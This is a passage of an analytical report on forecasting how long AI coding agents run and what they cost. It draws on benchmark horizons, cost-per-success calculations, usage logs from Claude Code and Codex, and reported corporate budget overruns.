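BRIDGE is useful for comparing benchmarks but not for forecasting a new task, because it needs many models' results on that same task. A user who had those results could estimate the chance of success directly from them, without estimating human time first. The method also gives no reliable estimate for tasks that no model has solved, so the researchers left such tasks out of their Cybench test.

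### Human time, runtime and cost

No published formula converts human time into an agent's runtime. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, but it doesn't report exact runtimes because they vary greatly with the provider and the setup. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's study, agents guessed a similar speedup of three to four times, but the study didn't measure how long professionals took.

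If "several times" means 3 to 8, a successful run on a 10-hour task would take 75 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes. That range doesn't apply to failed runs, which can go on until they reach a limit. It may also be too low for a typical task, since an agent is more likely to succeed at tasks that suit it.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a METR chart that shows the horizon each model reached with a given amount of spending per task. He divided the spending by the horizon to get a cost per hour of human work. At their cheapest points, the models ranged from $0.40 per hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. The cost of work that takes a human the same time can therefore differ between models by a factor of 100.

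The cost per hour also rose steeply near each model's limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 per hour at 2 hours, so a horizon 2.7 times as long required about 25 times the spending ($240 instead of $10). o3 cost $350 per hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, more than a person would cost.

Those figures are probably too high. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of the older o1, and Ord thinks the true costs could be several times lower. The figures are also budgets, which a typical run doesn't use up. A larger budget raises the horizon partly by letting the model complete tasks much longer than the horizon, so dividing the budget by the horizon overstates the cost of an ordinary task. Bai and colleagues found a weak correlation between experts' time estimates and token use, which is another reason not to derive a cost from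 human time alone.

### The cost of a success

As with restarts, the average cost of a success is the average cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, provided that attempts are independent. The average has to include failed attempts, which often run longer. Suppose the agent with a 10-hour horizon costs $5 per hour of human time:

| Human time | Cost of one attempt | Cost per success, METR's average slope | Cost per success, constant failure rate |
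|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | $12.50 | $16 | $15 |
| 10 hours | $50 | $100 | $100 |
| 20 hours | $100 | $282 | $400 |
| 40 hours | $200 | $864 | $3,200 |

The two curves give nearly the same result below the horizon, but their results differ almost fourfold at 40 hours. METR has no tasks of that length to test either curve.

Dividing a task can lower the cost of a success. If the user can check the work halfway, the 10-hour task becomes two 5-hour tasks, each of which the agent can repeat until it succeeds. The total cost falls from $100 to $77 with METR's average slope and to $71 with a constant failure rate. In Zhao's experiment, giving the model the correct result of step 24 and asking only for the second half reduced its error rate to that of a short task. But many tasks have no halfway result that anyone can check.

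In METR's data, too, attempts at the same task are often not independent. According to Zhao, in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeed or all fail, compared with about 60% if they were independent. He also cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the horizon at which four runs in a row all succeed half the time. That horizon was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one, but it would be about seven times shorter at METR's average slope if attempts were independent and all tasks of the same length were equally hard.

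GPT-5's pattern shows how this dependence affects the cost. Suppose the 10-hour agent always succeeds at a third of 10-hour tasks, never succeeds at another third and has an even chance on each attempt at the rest. The first attempt succeeds half the time, as before, but each failure makes it more likely that the task is one the agent can't do:

| Attempt | Chance of success if all earlier attempts failed | Cost per additional success |
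|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $100 |
| 2 | 17% | $300 |
| 3 | 10% | $500 |
| 4 | 5.6% | $900 |
| 5 | 2.9% | $1,700 |

If the attempts were independent, every row would show 50% and $100. If a person would do the task for $1,200, the user should hand it to them after four failures. If someone also has to spend an hour checking each attempt, at $120, each attempt costs $170 in total and the user should hand the task over after two failures.

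## Records of agents in use

Companies that operate agents can time every run, so their records show how long agents work on the tasks people actually give them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the length of turns in interactive use of Claude Code from late September 2025 to mid-February 2026. A turn begins when Claude starts working on a user's message and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

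The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Only the longest turns changed much in length. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes by early January, then fell to about 42.

The rise was smooth, but if better models alone had caused it, it should have come in jumps with new releases. Anthropic suggests that experienced users increasingly trusted the agent with ambitious tasks and that the product itself had improved. During the later decline, the number of users doubled, and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. The data can't separate these causes. But the length of the longest turns probably depends partly on who is using the agent, so a forecast based on old records could be wrong even if the model and harness stayed the same.

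Users also cut turns short, with new users interrupting Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Claude classified 17% of interruptions as the user stopping it because it was slow, hanging or doing too much. By these figures, users end roughly 1% of all turns for that reason, ten times the share of turns beyond the 99.9th percentile. Some of those turns would have gone on much longer, so the published tail probably understates how long the agent would run without interruption.

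### Other records of real sessions

Two research groups have published logs from smaller groups of users. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish them. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions from 43 developers, including the researchers themselves.

| Users and agent | Median turn | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
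|---|---|---|---|---|
| All interactive users, Claude Code | 45 s | not published | not published | 42 min |
| Open-source developers, Claude Code | 20 s | under 1.5 min | not published | 55 min |
| 43 developers, Claude Code and Codex | 38 s | 6.4 min | 43.9 min | not published |

Most turns took less than a minute in all three records. Among the 43 developers, one turn in a hundred lasted more than about 43 minutes, compared with one in a thousand in Anthropic's data. These developers used agents to build and evaluate computer systems, which can involve slow commands. Running tools took about 60% of the response time. The 4% of tool calls that lasted longer than a minute made up 85% of all tool time, so the length of a turn depends heavily on whether it includes one of these slow calls. A tool's name isn't enough to predict whether a call will be slow, because the same command-line tool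 can take milliseconds or many minutes.

These percentiles also show how well someone could forecast without knowing anything about the task. The logarithms of the times in the 43 developers' logs roughly follow a bell curve, so always guessing the median of 38 seconds would typically miss by a factor of about 4. A forecaster can improve on that only by telling quick questions from long jobs. The time a turn has already run also helps predict how much longer it will take. Half of the turns still running after 6.4 minutes need about another 6 minutes or more, and a tenth of them last more than 43.9 minutes in total.

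*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, adds up the time that each employee's Codex agents were active in a day. In June 2026 the median total was 2.5 hours and the 99th percentile was about 71 hours, which is possible because several agents can run at once. A total of 2.5 hours could be one long run or 200 turns of 45 seconds, so the totals give little help in forecasting a single run. They also leave out gaps of more than 30 minutes without output. Such gaps usually mean that the agent is waiting for the user, but a silent two-hour build would be left out too.

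### The user's share of the time

When a turn ends, the task is often unfinished. Baumann and colleagues found that users responded to about 46% of turns with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. An accurate forecast of how long one turn will take may therefore not predict when the whole task will be done.

Among the 43 developers, the average session stayed open for 8.2 hours, and the agent spent 92% of that time waiting for the user. Even with each pause capped at one hour, waiting still makes up 64%. To predict when work will be ready, users may have to forecast how quickly they will reply as well as how fast the agent will work.

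Users can also delay an agent during a turn. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action. According to Anthropic, new users turn off approval completely in about 20% of sessions and very experienced users in over 40%. Zhu and colleagues found that, in the Codex logs they analysed, 18.6% of the time between a tool call and its result went to something other than running the tool. They suspect that waiting for approval causes the longest of these delays.

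### What sessions cost

Costs also varied widely. Zhu and colleagues calculated what their sessions would have cost at the providers' list prices:

| Unit | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | $0.33 | $1.01 | $2.44 | $9.33 |
| One session | $0.61 | $9.70 | $13.40 | $178 |

The cheapest half of the sessions accounted for at most 3% of the total cost, and the most expensive 1% for at least 18%. If a team tries out an agent for 50 sessions before setting its budget, and those sessions are independent and resemble these, there is a 60% chance that none of them will cost $178 or more. A team that sees no such session will probably budget too little.

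A session can cost more when the user replies slowly, and no one could forecast that from the task description. After a tool result, the agents could read 97.5% of their input from the cache, but after a user's message they could read only 84.4%, because people often replied after the provider had deleted the cached text. For every token of new text, the providers had to reprocess 3.8 tokens because of these and other cache misses.

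How the person and the agent divide the work also seems to affect cost. In the open-source sessions where the agent wrote almost all of the code, the median cost was $2.71 per 100 lines that ended up in the project, compared with $0.92 where both wrote code. The two kinds of session may have involved different tasks, so the division of work may not explain the whole difference.

### Estimates of human working time

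Operators also use models to estimate how long a person would need for the tasks in their records. For example, OpenAI reported that by May 2026, 70.2% of individual Codex users had requested work that would take a person more than an hour. These estimates describe the size of the task rather than how long the agent ran.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) tested how accurate such estimates are. It used 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects whose developers had recorded both an estimate and the time they eventually spent. Claude saw only the title and description of each task. These are the correlations with the time spent:

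| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude's estimates ranked the tasks only slightly less well than the developers' did, which fits Anthropic's description of them as "only slightly worse". The gap is larger on the logarithmic scale, where the developers' estimates explain 45% of the variance in working time and Claude's explain 21%. The developers had the advantage of knowing the code and how long similar tasks had taken, and they may have adjusted the work to fit their estimates.

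Claude overestimated the time for short tasks and underestimated it for long ones, and overall it overestimated more often. Giving it ten examples of other tasks with their real times hardly improved its estimates. But in Smékal's experiment, a single trial run of the same task made cost forecasts far more accurate.

Claude's estimates barely changed when Anthropic reworded the question (correlations between versions were 0.89 to 0.93), but consistent estimates can still be far from correct.

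METR (2026) reported a higher correlation, 0.83 on the logarithmic scale, for a model that estimated human time from transcripts of agents' work. On average, its estimates were within a factor of 2 to 3 of the human figures. But there were only 34 human figures, and they were estimates by METR staff, not recorded times. The model also had the transcripts, whereas Claude had only a short description. The result shows that a model can agree with people's estimates of how long a task should take, but those estimates are often wrong too.

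An agent's runtime depends on how many calls it makes, the serving speed and when it stops, so even a perfect estimate of human time wouldn't be enough to predict it. The ratio between human time with and without AI also varies widely by task. In Claude's estimates for 100,000 conversations, AI saved about 20% of the time needed to check diagnostic images (a 1.25x speedup) and about 95% of the time needed to compile information from reports (a 20x speedup). These figures include the person's own time and come from the same model whose estimates were compressed, but they make it unlikely that dividing human time by one fixed number would predict the agent's runtime.

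### Plans, caps and overspending

When providers bill by the token, the customer bears the risk that a run will need more tokens than expected. A subscription limits the bill, but the customer still doesn't know how many tasks it will cover. A price comparison by Amplifying lists two ChatGPT plans, one at $100 a month with 5 times the usage of the cheaper Plus plan and one at $200 with 20 times. Customers can't convert these multiples into a number of tasks because, as Amplifying notes, the credits Codex uses depend on the mix of tokens, the model, the speed setting and the size of the task.

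Organizations can also limit their employees' spending. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) cited reports that Uber had used up its annual budget for AI coding tools in four months. Uber had encouraged the spending with an internal leaderboard that ranked teams by how much they used AI tools. According to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026), the company then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool.

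That limit is high compared with the spending of the 43 developers, whose sessions cost an average of about $940 per person over up to nine months. It would stop extreme use without affecting most people. But a monthly cap can also interrupt a nearly finished run, and it doesn't help an employee decide whether a particular task is worth starting.

Accurate forecasts for single runs probably wouldn't have prevented Uber's overrun. Total spending is the number of runs multiplied by their average cost, and the leaderboard rewarded employees for increasing the number of runs. In August, Uber's chief technology officer said the company had reduced its cost per token (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). Total spending can still rise if employees use more tokens.

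Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, reported that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed coding project with Claude over nearly five months before anyone noticed, an average of about $12,000 a day. An alert triggered when spending passed several times the forecast amount could have prevented most of this loss, even if the forecast was very rough.

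A much smaller company, Maxio, caught a similar problem sooner. Its chief executive told Lichtenberg that an agent had wasted about $1,000 in tokens in one weekend (*This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, 2026).

### Runs and forecasts that the records leave out

The published durations come mainly from sessions in which a person was working with the agent. Anthropic measured only interactive sessions because it has no reliable way to link separate requests from other companies' software into runs. Johnston and colleagues excluded work started by batch scripts. Such unattended runs may be the longest, and their users most need a forecast because nobody is there to stop the run.

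The open-source sessions may also leave out abandoned work. They come from a tool that links sessions to saved changes in the code, so a session that produced nothing may never enter the collection. Baumann and colleagues calculated that the average success rating of their sessions would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100 if abandoned sessions, scored zero, made up 20% of the total. The missing sessions could make typical runtimes look either too long or too short, since people may give up after one bad answer or after several hours.

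Users also choose which tasks to give agents. Someone who expects an agent to fail at a long job may split it into short requests or do it themselves, and the records then contain a series of short turns or nothing. If people begin to trust agents with whole jobs, typical turns could become much longer with no change in how fast agents work.

None of these records compares forecasts made before the runs with the time or money the runs took. The recorded durations can still supply typical values and ranges for a forecast. Researchers could run a first test of accuracy on the open-source sessions, which include both the agents' messages and the length of their work, by searching for estimates that agents gave before starting a task. The logs of the 43 developers can't be used this way because Zhu and colleagues removed the text to protect privacy. An operator could run a better test by requesting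 a forecast before each of a random sample of runs, in a separate session as in AgentTime, and hiding the forecast from the user.
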